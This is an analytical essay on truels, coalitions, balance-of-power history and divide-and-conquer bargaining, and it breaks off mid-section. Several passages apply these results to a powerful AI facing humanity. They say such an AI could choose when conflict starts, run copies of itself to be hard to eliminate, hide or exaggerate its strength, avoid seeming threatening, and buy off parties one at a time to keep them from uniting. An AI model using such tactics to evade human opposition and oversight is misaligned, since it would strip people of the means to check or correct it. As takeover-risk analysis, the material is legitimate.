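The British figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the strongest of the last three contestants went on to win. That contestant survived the last vote in 69% to 77% of episodes, depending on how the ties fell, and won 77% of finals against the second strongest. If the strongest did equally well in finals against the weakest, they won between 53% and 59% of episodes overall, compared with a third for three equal players. A clear lead in ability therefore still helped a great deal. But the strongest contestant had two advantages that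 a famous Diplomacy champion lacks. The contestants were strangers who played only once, so nobody had a reputation from earlier games, and those who had gone out had no further say in who won.

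## Can the strongest player be the least likely to survive?

In a truel, a duel among three players, a player can eliminate the strongest rival with a single shot and no ally, whereas a quiz-show contestant usually needed a second vote to do so. Under some rules, the most accurate shooter is then the least likely to survive.

Each player in a truel has a fixed accuracy, the probability that a shot hits its target, and everyone knows all three accuracies. A hit eliminates the target. In the usual version, each player wants to be the last one left. Players may fire in a fixed order, in random order or all at once, with limited or unlimited bullets. Some versions let a player pass, usually described as firing into the air.

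### One truel worked through

Suppose A never misses, B hits two times in three, and C hits one time in three. They have unlimited bullets, may pass, and take turns in the order C, B, A until one is left.

When A's turn comes, A will shoot B, because it is safer to face C's next shot than B's. B knows this, so B must try to hit A first. So nobody has a reason to fire at C while all three are alive.

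If C passes, B hits A with probability 2/3, and C then has the first shot in a duel with B. Let p be C's chance of winning that duel. Either C hits at once, or both miss and they start again, so p = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)p, which gives p = 3/7. If B misses A, which happens with probability 1/3, A kills B and C gets one shot at A. C's chance of survival is therefore

(2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63

If C fires at A instead and misses, C is no worse off than after passing. But if C hits, B has the first shot in the duel that follows, and C wins it only one time in seven. C's chance falls to

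(1/3)(1/7) + (2/3)(25/63) = 59/189

Firing at B is worse still, because a hit leaves C facing A with A about to shoot.

| Opening move | C (weakest) survives | B survives | A (strongest) survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| C passes | 25/63 (40%) | 24/63 (38%) | 14/63 (22%) |
| C fires at A | 59/189 (31%) | 102/189 (54%) | 28/189 (15%) |
| C fires at B | 50/189 (26%) | 48/189 (25%) | 91/189 (48%) |
| A has the first turn and fires at B | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

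If C goes first and everyone plays optimally, the weaker a player is, the better their chance of survival. The chances are the same if B goes first, because C's best first move is to pass. But if A goes first, A kills B and survives C's single shot two times in three. If the players draw lots for the first turn and then keep to the same rotation, A survives in 70 cases out of 189, C in 71 and B in 48. The strongest player's disadvantage here therefore comes largely from having to wait, and an AI that could choose when a conflict started might avoid it.

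### Who tends to win

The truel seems to have first appeared in Clark Kinnaird's 1946 book of puzzles. The economist Martin Shubik took it up in a 1954 essay on whether the fittest necessarily survive, and later gave it its name. Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict*, describes Shubik's example, in which three people hit with probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%. Their chances of survival, averaged over all possible orders of attack, were 26%, 49% and 82% respectively. These add up to more than 100%, so more than one person could survive. Shubik concluded that "it apparently does not pay to be slightly stronger than the others", but noted that in some truels the strongest player has the best chance.

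In the 1970s, the mathematician Marc Kilgour worked out the best strategies under many sets of rules. When players take turns in a fixed order, starting with the weakest, the weakest should either pass or fire at the strongest, depending on the three accuracies. Passing works when B is accurate enough to have a fair chance of hitting A. Suppose instead that A never misses, B hits 20% of the time and C 10%. C then survives about 15% of the time by passing and 16.5% by firing at A, because B alone will probably miss A. A survives 65% of the time even when both of the others fire at it.

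When the next shooter is drawn at random from the survivors, passing never helps, and each player should fire at the stronger of the other two. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, give the chances of winning for accuracies a > b > c:

P_A = a² / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]

P_B = b / (a + b + c)

P_C = c(c + 2a) / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]

With the accuracies of the worked example, these come to 3/8, 1/3 and 7/24, so the strongest is now the favourite. With accuracies of 100%, 80% and 50%, the order reverses, and the strongest wins 29% of the time, the middle player 35% and the weakest 36%. *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (Archetti, 2011) derives conditions under which the weakest does better than the strongest, and they require the weakest player's accuracy to be more than about 41% of the strongest player's. When the order is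 random, a player who is far more accurate than both rivals is therefore not the least likely to survive.

Toral and Amengual modeled how players fare over many truels rather than one, drawing groups of three from a population with every level of accuracy. The best shots won most often when the firing order was random, but when the weakest always fired first, the most frequent winners had an accuracy of about 57%.

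Adding players makes things worse for the most accurate one. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral simulated larger contests with a random firing order. With four players, the best shots were the most likely to be eliminated first, and the most frequent winners had an accuracy of about 45%. As the number of players rose to 50, the winners were increasingly the worst shots. Under the extended Elo formula the strongest player is always the favourite, but in these contests the strongest can become the least likely to win because the others choose to aim at them.

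### Truels with human players

Cole reviews truels that psychologists ran in the late 1960s, in which three players attacked one another's points. In one he ran with James Phillips, both weaker players attacked the strongest more often than they attacked each other. The players could also talk and form alliances, so the experiment couldn't show whether being strongest was a handicap in itself. Cole then repeated it without alliances. People again tended to attack the strongest, but the strongest was not the least likely to survive.

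One likely reason is that Shubik's theory assumed people would always attack the strongest player, when in fact they did so often but not always. The result also depends heavily on how much stronger the strongest player is. In Cole's 1970 experiment, each player started with 20 points, and each player's attacks destroyed a fixed number of the target's points. Suppose all three attack at once, and each always attacks the stronger of the other two. If their attacks destroy 9, 6 and 3 points, the weakest wins without losing a point. If they destroy 10, 6 and 2, all three are eliminated. If they destroy 11, 6 and 1, the strongest wins.

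*Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel* (Hartman, 1970) measured strength by how many points a player started with, and each attack destroyed one point. The two weaker players attacked the strongest quite consistently. The strongest didn't always attack the second strongest, although under the theory it should have, and its choice varied with how the points were divided.

Cole also tested whether people would stop fighting if they could. He paid students by the hour and doubled the pay of whoever had the most points in each group of three after six hours of play. In some games, players could pass instead of attacking, end the game by cooperating and share the points. Adding this option alone didn't reduce the fighting. Cole thought this was because communication was restricted and each player would have had to trust both of the others.

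When players could form alliances, they tended to play alone if their partner was free to betray them, and formed alliances if the rules made them binding. If allies had to share the winnings in proportion to strength, the middle and weakest players almost always allied. If they had to share equally, the middle player allied with either the strongest or the weakest.

The experiments are more than fifty years old, and the players were students competing for small sums. The results suggest that people readily target the strongest player, but that this alone may not be enough to defeat that player. They also suggest that a shared enemy doesn't make people trust each other.

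In *Truels and strategies for survival* (2019), Dorraki, Allison and Abbott simulated a million truels for each combination of accuracies, with the weakest player firing first. They found that passing greatly widened the range of cases in which the weakest player was the most likely to survive.

### What the paradox needs

The strongest player does badly in a truel partly because it is as easy to hit as anyone else. Archetti changed this by reducing a shooter's accuracy by a fraction of the target's accuracy, so that good shots are also hard to hit. When three players with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% fire in random order, they win the basic game 30%, 33% and 37% of the time. If the reduction is a quarter of the target's accuracy, the figures become 40%, 32% and 28%, making the strongest player the most likely to win. An AI that could run copies of itself in many places might be much harder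 to eliminate than its opponents, in which case this version would be the better model.

The disadvantage also matters only if the strongest player faces two rivals at once often enough. Archetti modelled a population in which some contests are truels and the rest are duels. If the strongest type always hits and the next best hits 80% of the time, the strongest type holds its place as long as fewer than a third of contests are truels.

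Negotiation may not make things worse for the strongest player, because the other two can both want it gone and still disagree about who should take the risk of removing it. In the worked example, suppose B and C agree that both will fire at A. If C keeps the agreement on its first turn, B's chance of survival rises from 38% to 54% and A's falls from 22% to 15%. But C's chance falls from 40% to 31%, so C would rather promise to fire at A and then miss on purpose. B could hardly prove it, because C misses two shots in three anyway. According to Math Tourist's *Truel in the Sun* (2020), Kilgour and the political scientist Steven Brams found in 1997 that pacts in truels are fragile under many rules.

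The supply of bullets also affects who survives. In one version of the game, three perfect shots have one bullet each, fire in turn and care more about staying alive than about being the only survivor. If the first kills the second, the third kills the first. The first does better to fire into the air, because the second will then shoot the third, and the first and second both survive. With unlimited bullets, perhaps nobody fires, since anyone who kills one rival becomes the other's target. Kilgour and Brams found that this deterrent also depends on nobody knowing when the game will end. If everyone knows which shot will be the last, the player who takes it can fire without being shot in return, so the others have a reason to shoot earlier.

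When all three players fire at once, the strongest can't protect itself by killing a rival first. Suppose the players in the worked example fire this way, each aiming at the stronger of the other two. A always kills B in the first exchange, but B or C hits A seven times in nine. C is the sole survivor 78% of the time and A only 15%. In the remaining 7%, A and C kill each other in the second exchange, so nobody survives.

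The strongest player does better if a hit converts the target instead of eliminating them. Amengual and Toral describe a version in which three people hold different opinions and try to convert one another until all agree, with accuracy as the chance of persuading someone. With accuracies of 100%, 80% and 50%, the most persuasive person's opinion wins 39% of the time, the second's 38% and the third's 23%. In the corresponding shooting game, the strongest player was the least likely to win. When an opinion gains a convert, two people argue for it and only one against it.

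All the results so far depend on the players knowing how strong the others are. If nobody knows, and everyone in the random-order game picks targets at random, each player's chance of winning is proportional to their accuracy. In the worked example, that gives A 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. Compared with the game where accuracies are known, A's chance rises by 1/8, C's falls by 1/8, and B's doesn't change. Dorraki and colleagues found something similar for a fixed order. When the weakest player chose its target at random while the other two still attacked the strongest, the weakest was the favourite only in a narrow range of cases.

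A strong player gains even more if it hides its accuracy while the others' accuracies are known. Under the original rules, C fires first and A last. If B and C both believe A is harmless, they fire at each other. If either hits, A kills the survivor on its turn. A is in danger only if both miss, because A then kills B and C gets one shot at A. A therefore dies with probability (2/3)(1/3)(1/3), or 2/27, and survives 93% of the time, compared with 22% when its accuracy was known.

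Hiding skill would have been a mistake on the quiz show, but in a truel a reputation for accuracy gives no protection while all three players are alive. Dorraki and colleagues cite an argument from legal studies that strong parties similarly play down their strength to lawmakers, hiring lobbyists and buying advertisements to present themselves as victims of unfair treatment. In the truel, A needs to hide its skill only until one of the others is dead, because the remaining opponent then has nobody to combine with.

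## Do weaker parties combine against the strongest?

In a truel, two weak players may fail to combine because neither wants to risk firing first. Allies also have to worry that they might turn on each other after they win. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this problem for juntas and similar regimes, where no court can enforce a deal.

### Alliances that survive their own victory

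Each party in the model has a fixed strength. A group can eliminate everybody else if it holds more than half the remaining parties' total strength. Those it eliminates get nothing, and the survivors share power in proportion to their strengths. Since nobody can make a binding promise, the winners may then turn on one another under the same rule. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup could eliminate the other members and then avoid being split in the same way.

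A pair of allies is self-enforcing only if the two are exactly equal in strength. Otherwise, the stronger holds more than half of their combined strength and will remove the weaker. Three unequal parties can hold together as long as none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of those two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses.

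| Strengths | What happens | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 6 | The two equals have 12 against 10, and neither can then beat the other | 6 and 6 |
| 10, 7, 5 | The 7 and the 5 could win, but the 7 would then remove the 5, so the 5 refuses | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The three weaker parties have 12 against 10, and no two of them would hold together without the third | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | The 13 outweighs the other three combined | 13 |

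In the first two cases the weaker parties have the same combined strength, and only the split between them differs. In the third case, the party with strength 10 can't break up the alliance by recruiting one or two of its members, because they know it would outweigh them and could then remove them. The strongest party's strength therefore makes it a poor ally, which stops mattering once it can win alone. It is certain to be eliminated with a strength of 10 but rules alone with 13.

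Having more power can also put a party at risk. If the party of 10 had only 4.5, the self-enforcing coalition with the least total power would be the parties with 3, 4 and 4.5, and it would remove the party with 5 instead. In a follow-up model with no fixed end, Acemoglu and colleagues found that members of a junta may try to reduce their own power to stay in the group that ends up ruling. They also found that stable ruling coalitions are larger without democratic institutions than in a democracy, where the smallest winning coalition forms, as Riker argued. This is because a junta member who helps to shrink the group may be helping to bring about its own removal.

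That result holds only if the players care enough about the future. Otherwise, they form the smaller coalitions. In the second case, a short-sighted 5 would join the 7 for the immediate gain and the 10 would fall, so caution about the future can protect the strongest party.

In the model, even allies with strengths of 6.1 and 5.9 could not trust each other, because the stronger would be certain to win a war between them and would lose nothing by fighting it. Real wars cause losses and their results are uncertain, so roughly equal allies may be safe enough. The model also leaves out spoils. Suppose the 7 and the 5 could divide the strength of the 10 they defeated, with 4 going to the 7 and 6 to the 5. Both would then have 11, and the alliance would hold. But the weaker ally would have to receive the larger share before the stronger one could change its mind.

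### Balancing, bandwagoning and leaving it to others

Balance-of-power theory is the best-known argument that weaker states combine against the strongest. Kenneth Waltz gave the standard modern version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states, so each has to see to its own survival. When one grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others build up their own forces (internal balancing) or form alliances (external balancing). As a result, no state should achieve lasting hegemony, meaning control over the others' foreign policy.

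Stephen Walt revised this view in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its strength, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. This explains why western Europe allied with the United States against the Soviet Union after 1945, although the United States was stronger.

Bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, means joining the strongest or most threatening party. Some states do it out of fear. Others do it for a share of the winnings, which the political scientist Randall Schweller called bandwagoning for profit. States may also pass the buck, leaving others to resist.

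Buck-passing can prevent an alliance that everyone wants. Suppose five states would each lose 10 if a would-be hegemon succeeded, and any three of them can stop it by fighting, but each state that fights loses 3. Every state would rather lose 3 than 10, but would most like to be one of the two that stay out and lose nothing. If the five can't arrange who will fight, one equilibrium is for each to join with a probability of about 66%. Three or more then join 78% of the time, and the hegemon succeeds the other 22%. In another equilibrium nobody resists, since a state that fought alone would lose 13 instead of 10.

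Neighbours of the strongest state have more reason to balance than distant states do, because they are the most likely victims and can fight from their own defences. Very weak states have the least reason, because their help would hardly change the result. But Lawson's *Beyond Balancing* surveys three situations in which states close to an expanding power could see the danger clearly, and balancing did not predominate in any of them.

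### Seven coalitions against France

Historians usually count seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815. Napoleon took power there in 1799. The first five coalitions failed.

| Coalition | Main members | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Spain, Britain | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795 and Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Russia withdrew, Austria lost and made peace in 1801, Britain in 1802 |
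| Third, 1805 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Prussia stayed out, and Austria made peace after Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | Austria stayed out, Napoleon crushed Prussia, and Russia became his ally |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | Prussia stayed out, Russia was nominally on Napoleon's side, and Austria lost |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Britain, Sweden | Napoleon abdicated |

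Until 1813, Napoleon never had to fight Austria, Prussia and Russia in the same war. Prussia stayed out in 1805 because it hoped to gain Hanover from him, and Austria stayed out the next year because it had not recovered from Austerlitz. Several smaller German states sided with Napoleon and benefited, and the rulers of Bavaria and Württemberg became kings. When he invaded Russia in 1812, Prussian and Austrian troops marched with him.

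Napoleon lost most of an army of roughly half a million men when he invaded Russia in 1812. Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria followed in August. At the battle of Leipzig in October, the allies had more than 300,000 men to his 200,000 or so. Bavaria had deserted him days earlier, and Saxon units went over to the allies during the fighting. The following March, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised that each would keep 150,000 men in the field and that none would make a separate peace. Napoleon abdicated in April. When he returned in 1815, the same four powers renewed their alliance and defeated him again.

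Europe did eventually stop the strongest state, as supporters of the theory can point out, but it took more than twenty years, and the winning coalition formed only after Napoleon had lost most of his army by invading Russia. Defeated states could join new coalitions because they survived. Napoleon took about half of Prussia's territory in 1807 but left it a government and a small army, which Prussia rebuilt using some French methods. An opponent that permanently disarmed the states it defeated would not have given Prussia or Austria another chance.

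The winners then nearly did what the allies in the model fear. They quarrelled over Poland and Saxony, and in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France, their defeated enemy, against Prussia and Russia. They avoided war by dividing the disputed land. Diplomats of the period called this compensation, and it resembles the division of spoils that would hold the 7 and the 5 together.

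### The record outside modern Europe

Waltz claimed that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe, the system the theory was designed to explain. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of other systems, covering the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

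They used a strict definition, under which a state balances only if it acts to check the state that might come to dominate the whole system. If it allies with that state against a dangerous neighbour, it is bandwagoning. Walt would call the same alliance balancing if the neighbour was the greater threat. A count of how often states balance therefore depends heavily on the definition, and the strict one suits the question of whether the strongest party goes unchecked.

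These cases repeatedly ended in hegemony. Kaufman and colleagues thought this alone would refute the theory, and they also checked whether states had tried to balance and failed. A reader's summary of the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), reports that balancing played a role only about half the time. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), a journal article presenting the eight studies, concludes that lasting hegemonies form routinely and that balancing does little to explain the cases where they don't.

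Some alliances failed because, as described above, states hoped that others would bear the cost or could not put their quarrels aside. In China, the state of Qin faced several alliances of its rivals, but they repeatedly broke up, partly because Qin worked to divide them. Qin conquered the last of six rival states in 221 BCE.

States also often can't tell whom to balance against. Several states may want hegemony at once, so an alliance against one can help another. In 201 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon, the threat closest to them. Rome defeated Macedon, then the Seleucid empire to the east, and by 168 BCE it had abolished the Macedonian kingdom and dominated the region. Rhodes and Pergamon had balanced against the wrong power, but their choice looked reasonable at the time because a distant power usually seems less dangerous than a near one, even if it is stronger.

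Weaker states can also keep up with a leader by copying whatever made it strong. Kaufman and colleagues point out that such reforms usually hurt powerful people at home, who resist them. Meanwhile the leader may be getting better at governing what it conquers, which Qin and Rome both did well. If each conquest adds to its strength, unlike in the model with fixed strengths, the others have less and less time to combine.

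Resistance sometimes worked. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, only about thirty of several hundred Greek cities fought it. Thebes sided with the Persians and Argos stayed neutral. The thirty won anyway, helped by the sea between Greece and most of Persia's empire. Strong local identities also help, because people attached to their community resist foreign rule and rebel against it later. Outside powers can help too. Russia and, later, the United States joined European wars against states that might otherwise have dominated the continent.

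In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and thought the evidence against balance as the normal condition of world politics was strong. He allowed that a weaker theory might survive. In a Duck of Minerva blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he explained that the weaker version separates the behaviour Waltz described from the results Waltz predicted, so states may often try to balance even though a dominant power often emerges.

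### Replies from balance-of-power theorists

Waltz defended his theory by arguing that a world with one dominant state is the least durable arrangement, though he did not claim to know how long it would last. Some hegemonies have fallen to the kind of coalition he described. The Babylonians and the Medes together destroyed the Assyrian capital, Nineveh, in 612 BCE. But by then Assyria had been the strongest power in the region for more than a century, and Rome dominated the Mediterranean for several centuries. A theory that allows such long delays is very hard to refute, and it is little comfort to people living under the hegemon.

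Other defenders limit the claim to the cases where it holds. Levy and Thompson (2002), in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, complained that hardly anyone had tested the central proposition systematically. The published version of their study found that great powers did tend to combine against Europe's leading land power, but mainly when it held about a third or more of the great powers' total military strength. Their later article, *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), found much less balancing against the leading sea powers, such as Britain in the nineteenth century. When a sea power held a larger share of the world's naval strength, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it.

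They explained the difference by what the two kinds of power wanted. A land power with a large army may take its neighbours' territory, while a sea power mostly wants access to markets. This supports Walt's view that states respond to threats more than to strength. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), Walt applied this view again to the reactions to Donald Trump's threats against other countries, and wrote that nobody should be surprised by them. If Walt is right, whether people united against an AI system would depend largely on how threatening it seemed, and a system that traded with people and seized nothing might meet little organised resistance even after it had become the strongest party.

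The number of powers may also matter. If there are only three and it takes both of the weaker ones to stop the strongest, neither can leave the job to the other. But *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) examined the few clear historical cases of systems with three great powers and found them more prone to devastating great-power wars than systems with two or with more than three. An alliance between the weaker two can also break down. In 208, before China split into three states, the two sides that became the weaker states, Shu and Wu, combined to defeat the strongest warlord, Cao Cao. In 219 Wu seized territory from its ally, and the two fought a war before they made peace. The strongest state conquered Shu in 263, and its successor conquered Wu in 280.

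The lack of a military alliance against the United States after the Cold War is hard to reconcile with the theory that weaker states combine against the strongest. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth answered that balancing stops working once the leading state's power passes a threshold, because opposing it is no longer worthwhile. Stuenkel (2015) looked for exceptions among the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). He counted their refusal to help isolate Russia in 2014 as balancing, but mostly did not count their creation of new international institutions. Critics of such broad uses of "balancing" reply that the behaviour is ordinary diplomatic friction.

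The threshold has the same effect as the step from 10 to 13 in the model. The weaker parties can still win if they trust one another, but only until the leader crosses it. They therefore have to act before then, when the leader looks least dangerous and each of them is most tempted to leave the work to the others.

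## How can a strong party keep its rivals divided?

Weaker parties often fail to unite even when no one interferes, but a strong party can also work to keep them apart, as Qin did. It can defeat them one at a time or pay some of them to stand aside, and the payments can be surprisingly small.

### One battle at a time

Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a conflict between two political movements as a chain of battles. One movement, called the defenders here, wants to stop AI from replacing people at work. The other, the attackers, wants AI to spread without such limits. Both movements consist of people, but the mathematics could apply to any two sides, including humanity and an AI.

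The defenders have m parts of equal strength and the attackers have n. The attackers' total strength is s times the defenders'. In each battle, one part from each side fights, and its chance of winning is proportional to its strength. A defending part has 1/m of its side's strength and an attacking part has s/n, so the defenders win a battle with probability

p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

The battlefields lie in a row, and whenever a side wins, the fighting moves one step into the other's territory. The defenders win the war once they are n battles ahead, and the attackers win once they are m battles ahead. Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin, because it works like two gamblers who start with m and n coins and bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left. The defenders' chance of winning the war is

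q = [1 − (sm/n)^m] / [1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)]

If sm/n is exactly 1, every battle is even and q is m/(m + n).

Suppose that the attackers fight as one body, so n = 1, and that the defenders are 1.5 times as strong, so s = 2/3:

| Number of parts the defenders have | Chance of winning each battle | Chance of winning the war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 43% | 57% |
| 4 | 27% | 37% |
| 10 | 13% | 15% |

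Splitting in two hurts the defenders only a little, because they can now lose a battle and fight on, while a single defeat still finishes the attackers. Splitting into ten parts lets the defenders survive many more defeats, but this hardly helps, because each part loses about seven battles in eight and every loss leaves more ground to win back.

Park and Tegmark also vary the role of luck. If the odds in a battle are the square of the ratio of strengths, luck matters less, and the defenders' chances in the four cases become 69%, 47%, 14% and 2%. If the odds are the square root of that ratio, luck matters more, and the defenders do better split in two (62%) than united (55%).

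In the model, splitting also helps defenders who are much stronger than their opponent, but this is an artefact. Against a single attacker with a quarter of their strength, they win 80% of the time united and 86% in two parts. This happens because m measures both how divided the defenders are and how many defeats they can survive, so a united side has to stake everything on one battle. A real alliance under one command could keep forces in reserve without quarrelling. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent and confine their main argument to that case.

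The number n has the same double meaning for the attackers. If they could fall two battles behind without losing strength, as an AI with copies of itself in many places perhaps could, the united defenders' chance in the original example would fall from 60% to 42%. If both sides could, the defenders' chance would rise to 77%, because a longer war favours the stronger side. The model keeps each side's strength fixed, so division would harm the defenders more than the table shows if their opponent grew with each conquest.

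Park and Tegmark illustrate the model with military campaigns. In Operation Compass, in the winter of 1940–41, about 36,000 British troops faced 150,000 Italians in North Africa and took 130,000 prisoners, because the Italian positions were too far apart to support one another. The Italians were one army under one government, though, so they were divided by distance rather than by conflicting interests. Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97 is a closer match. With 38,000 men against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, he forced Piedmont to surrender and then turned on Austria. These cases show that the method can work, but not how often, because Park and Tegmark chose them as illustrations.

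### Why members refuse to unite

In the second half of the model, the defenders vote on whether to combine into fewer parts. Each member who agrees pays a cost c at once. If the defenders win, each receives a benefit b in every later period, and r is the rate at which a member discounts the future. A lasting victory is then worth b/(e^r − 1) today, and a member refuses to unite if

[b / (e^r − 1)] × [q(united) − q(divided)] < c

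In the example above, uniting four parts into one raises the chance of winning by 23 percentage points, so members should agree to it if they value a lasting victory at more than about 4.4 times their cost. Uniting two parts adds only 3 points, so they would have to value victory at about 31 times their cost.

Park and Tegmark name five kinds of members who refuse. Myopic members have a high discount rate, r. If each period is a year, a member who discounts the future at 5% would give up as much as four and a half years' benefit to unite the four parts, while one who discounts it at 50% would give up only about four months' benefit. Naive members underestimate what they would lose if the other side won, so b looks small to them compared with c. Collaborationist members believe they would gain from the other side's victory, so b is negative for them and they refuse even if c is zero.

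Defeatist and complacent members misjudge the attackers' strength relative to the defenders'. A defeatist who thinks the attackers are 20 times as strong expects the defenders to win 1% of the time if they are split into four parts and 5% if they are united, and sees little reason to unite for so small a gain. A complacent member thinks the attackers are so weak that the defenders will win even if divided. An opponent that wants to prevent an alliance could therefore exaggerate its own strength or hide it, and might do both to different audiences.

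Park and Tegmark collected statements by AI executives and researchers that would encourage each of these beliefs if people took them at face value. For complacency, they quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. For defeatism, they quote the researcher Rich Sutton, who called the succession to AI inevitable. They accept that the statements don't prove intent to divide people, and Ng and Sutton may have just said what they thought.

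Park and Tegmark have better evidence of intent in the case of Keep America Beautiful, an American charity that campaigns against litter. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, founded it, and its advertisements moved the blame for packaging waste from manufacturers to individuals. They argue that this split environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter now from those who wanted less packaging.

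The voting rule is unrealistic because it lets a single collaborationist stop everybody else from uniting. It also prevents anyone from staying out while the others unite, so the model leaves out buck-passing. The attackers in the model never offer the defenders anything, but in practice a strong party can make its rivals separate offers as well as influence their beliefs.

### Buying consent one party at a time

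Suppose three towns share a river, and an outsider gains control of it if any two of them sign a treaty. Each town is 9 better off if the outsider fails, but a town that signs gives up that 9 whatever the others do. Control of the river is worth 20 to the outsider. The outsider approaches the towns one at a time, and everyone sees each answer.

If exactly one of the first two towns has signed, the third and last town's choice decides the outcome. That town will ask for 9, and the outsider will pay because 9 is less than 20.

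Once the first town has signed, the second town will lose its 9 even if it refuses, because the outsider will buy the third town instead. So the second town signs for a token payment.

The first town can foresee this. If it refuses, the outsider needs both of the other towns and has to pay each of them 9. The outsider would still pay that total of 18 to win a prize of 20, and the first town would lose its 9 and get nothing in return. So the first town also signs for a token payment. The outsider gets the river for almost nothing and gains about 20, while the towns lose 27 in total.

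The price depends on the outsider's prize. If the prize is between 9 and 18, the outsider would give up if the first town refused, so it has to pay that town 9 and gets the second for a token payment. If the prize is below 9, the outsider fails.

It also depends on the outsider not needing every town to sign. If it needed all three signatures, every town would be pivotal, and the outsider would have to pay 27. If it needed six signatures out of ten, any prize above 54 would let it take control for almost nothing, although the ten towns would lose 90 in total.

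Economists worked this out for exclusive contracts, in which a customer promises to buy from only one seller. A new competitor may need a minimum number of customers to cover its costs, so an established seller can keep it out by signing up enough customers, even though they would all gain from competition. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley published the original argument in 1991. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected it and showed that the seller doesn't have to rely on customers failing to coordinate if it can offer them different terms or approach them in turn.

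Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in *Naked Exclusion*, replied that such contracts normally cost a firm too much to be worthwhile, except under limited conditions. One is that firms in the industry can't operate below a minimum size. For the towns, the equivalent condition is that no town can keep the outsider away by itself. The theory also fits poorly with the American Supreme Court cases that shaped the law on exclusive contracts.

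The first town must also believe that the outsider really would pay 18 for the other two, or it won't sign for a token. In bargaining experiments, people often reject insultingly small offers even when refusing costs them money, so an outsider might have to pay more than a token, but still much less than 27.

Lawsuits can produce the same result. Spier and Che (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, studied one defendant facing several plaintiffs, where a trial has fixed costs. Suppose three plaintiffs are each sure to win 10, and a trial costs 12, which they share equally. Together they can expect 18 after costs. The defendant offers the first plaintiff 6, the same amount that plaintiff would get from a joint trial. The second would now have to split the cost with only one partner, leaving 4, and so accepts 4. The third would have to spend 12 to win 10, and so settles for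 almost nothing. The defendant pays about 10 in total. Spier and Che found that the plaintiffs lose more when there are more of them and when the defendant makes its offers in turn.

### Answering together

The towns could protect themselves by changing how they bargain:

| How the towns bargain | Prize above which the outsider succeeds | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| They answer separately, one after another | 9 | 9, or almost nothing if the prize is above 18 |
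| They all receive offers at once and can talk before answering | 18 | 18 |
| They can also pay one another to refuse, or make a binding promise to act together | 27 | at least 27 |

If the towns receive their offers at the same time and can talk, any two of them can agree to refuse everything below 9. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, because its own signature might give the outsider control. So the outsider has to pay two towns 9 each. The third town still loses 9, and it would pay the others up to 9 in total to refuse. If it can make such payments, the outsider has to outbid all three towns and pay 27.

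A binding promise has the same effect. If no town can sign without the consent of the other two, the outsider has to compensate all three. It can still succeed if its prize is larger than their combined loss, but then it can leave every town at least as well off as before.

Towns in one country can ask a court to enforce such a promise. States usually can't, and the allies who promised in 1814 not to make a separate peace had to rely on one another's interest in defeating Napoleon. Parties without a court can put up deposits. If each town gives 14 to a neutral bank and loses it by signing, the outsider will have to pay at least 28 for two signatures. But the towns have to trust the bank, and the outsider may try to buy it.

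The plaintiffs could also give one lawyer sole authority to settle for all three. The defendant then can't split off any of them and has to offer about 18, but the lawyer becomes the obvious person to bribe.

### Threats and bribes that cost nothing

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009), in *Divide and Conquer*, classify the ways a third party can stop others from cooperating. They use two standard games, the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

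In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a stag is worth 5 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting alone for the stag brings nothing. Both would like to hunt the stag, but a hunter should do so only if the other is at least 60% likely to turn up. A landowner who wants to save the stag can cut off communication or spread a rumour so that each hunter doubts the other. The landowner can also fine anyone who hunts the stag, and a fine above 2 makes the hare the better choice even if the other hunter is certain to turn up.

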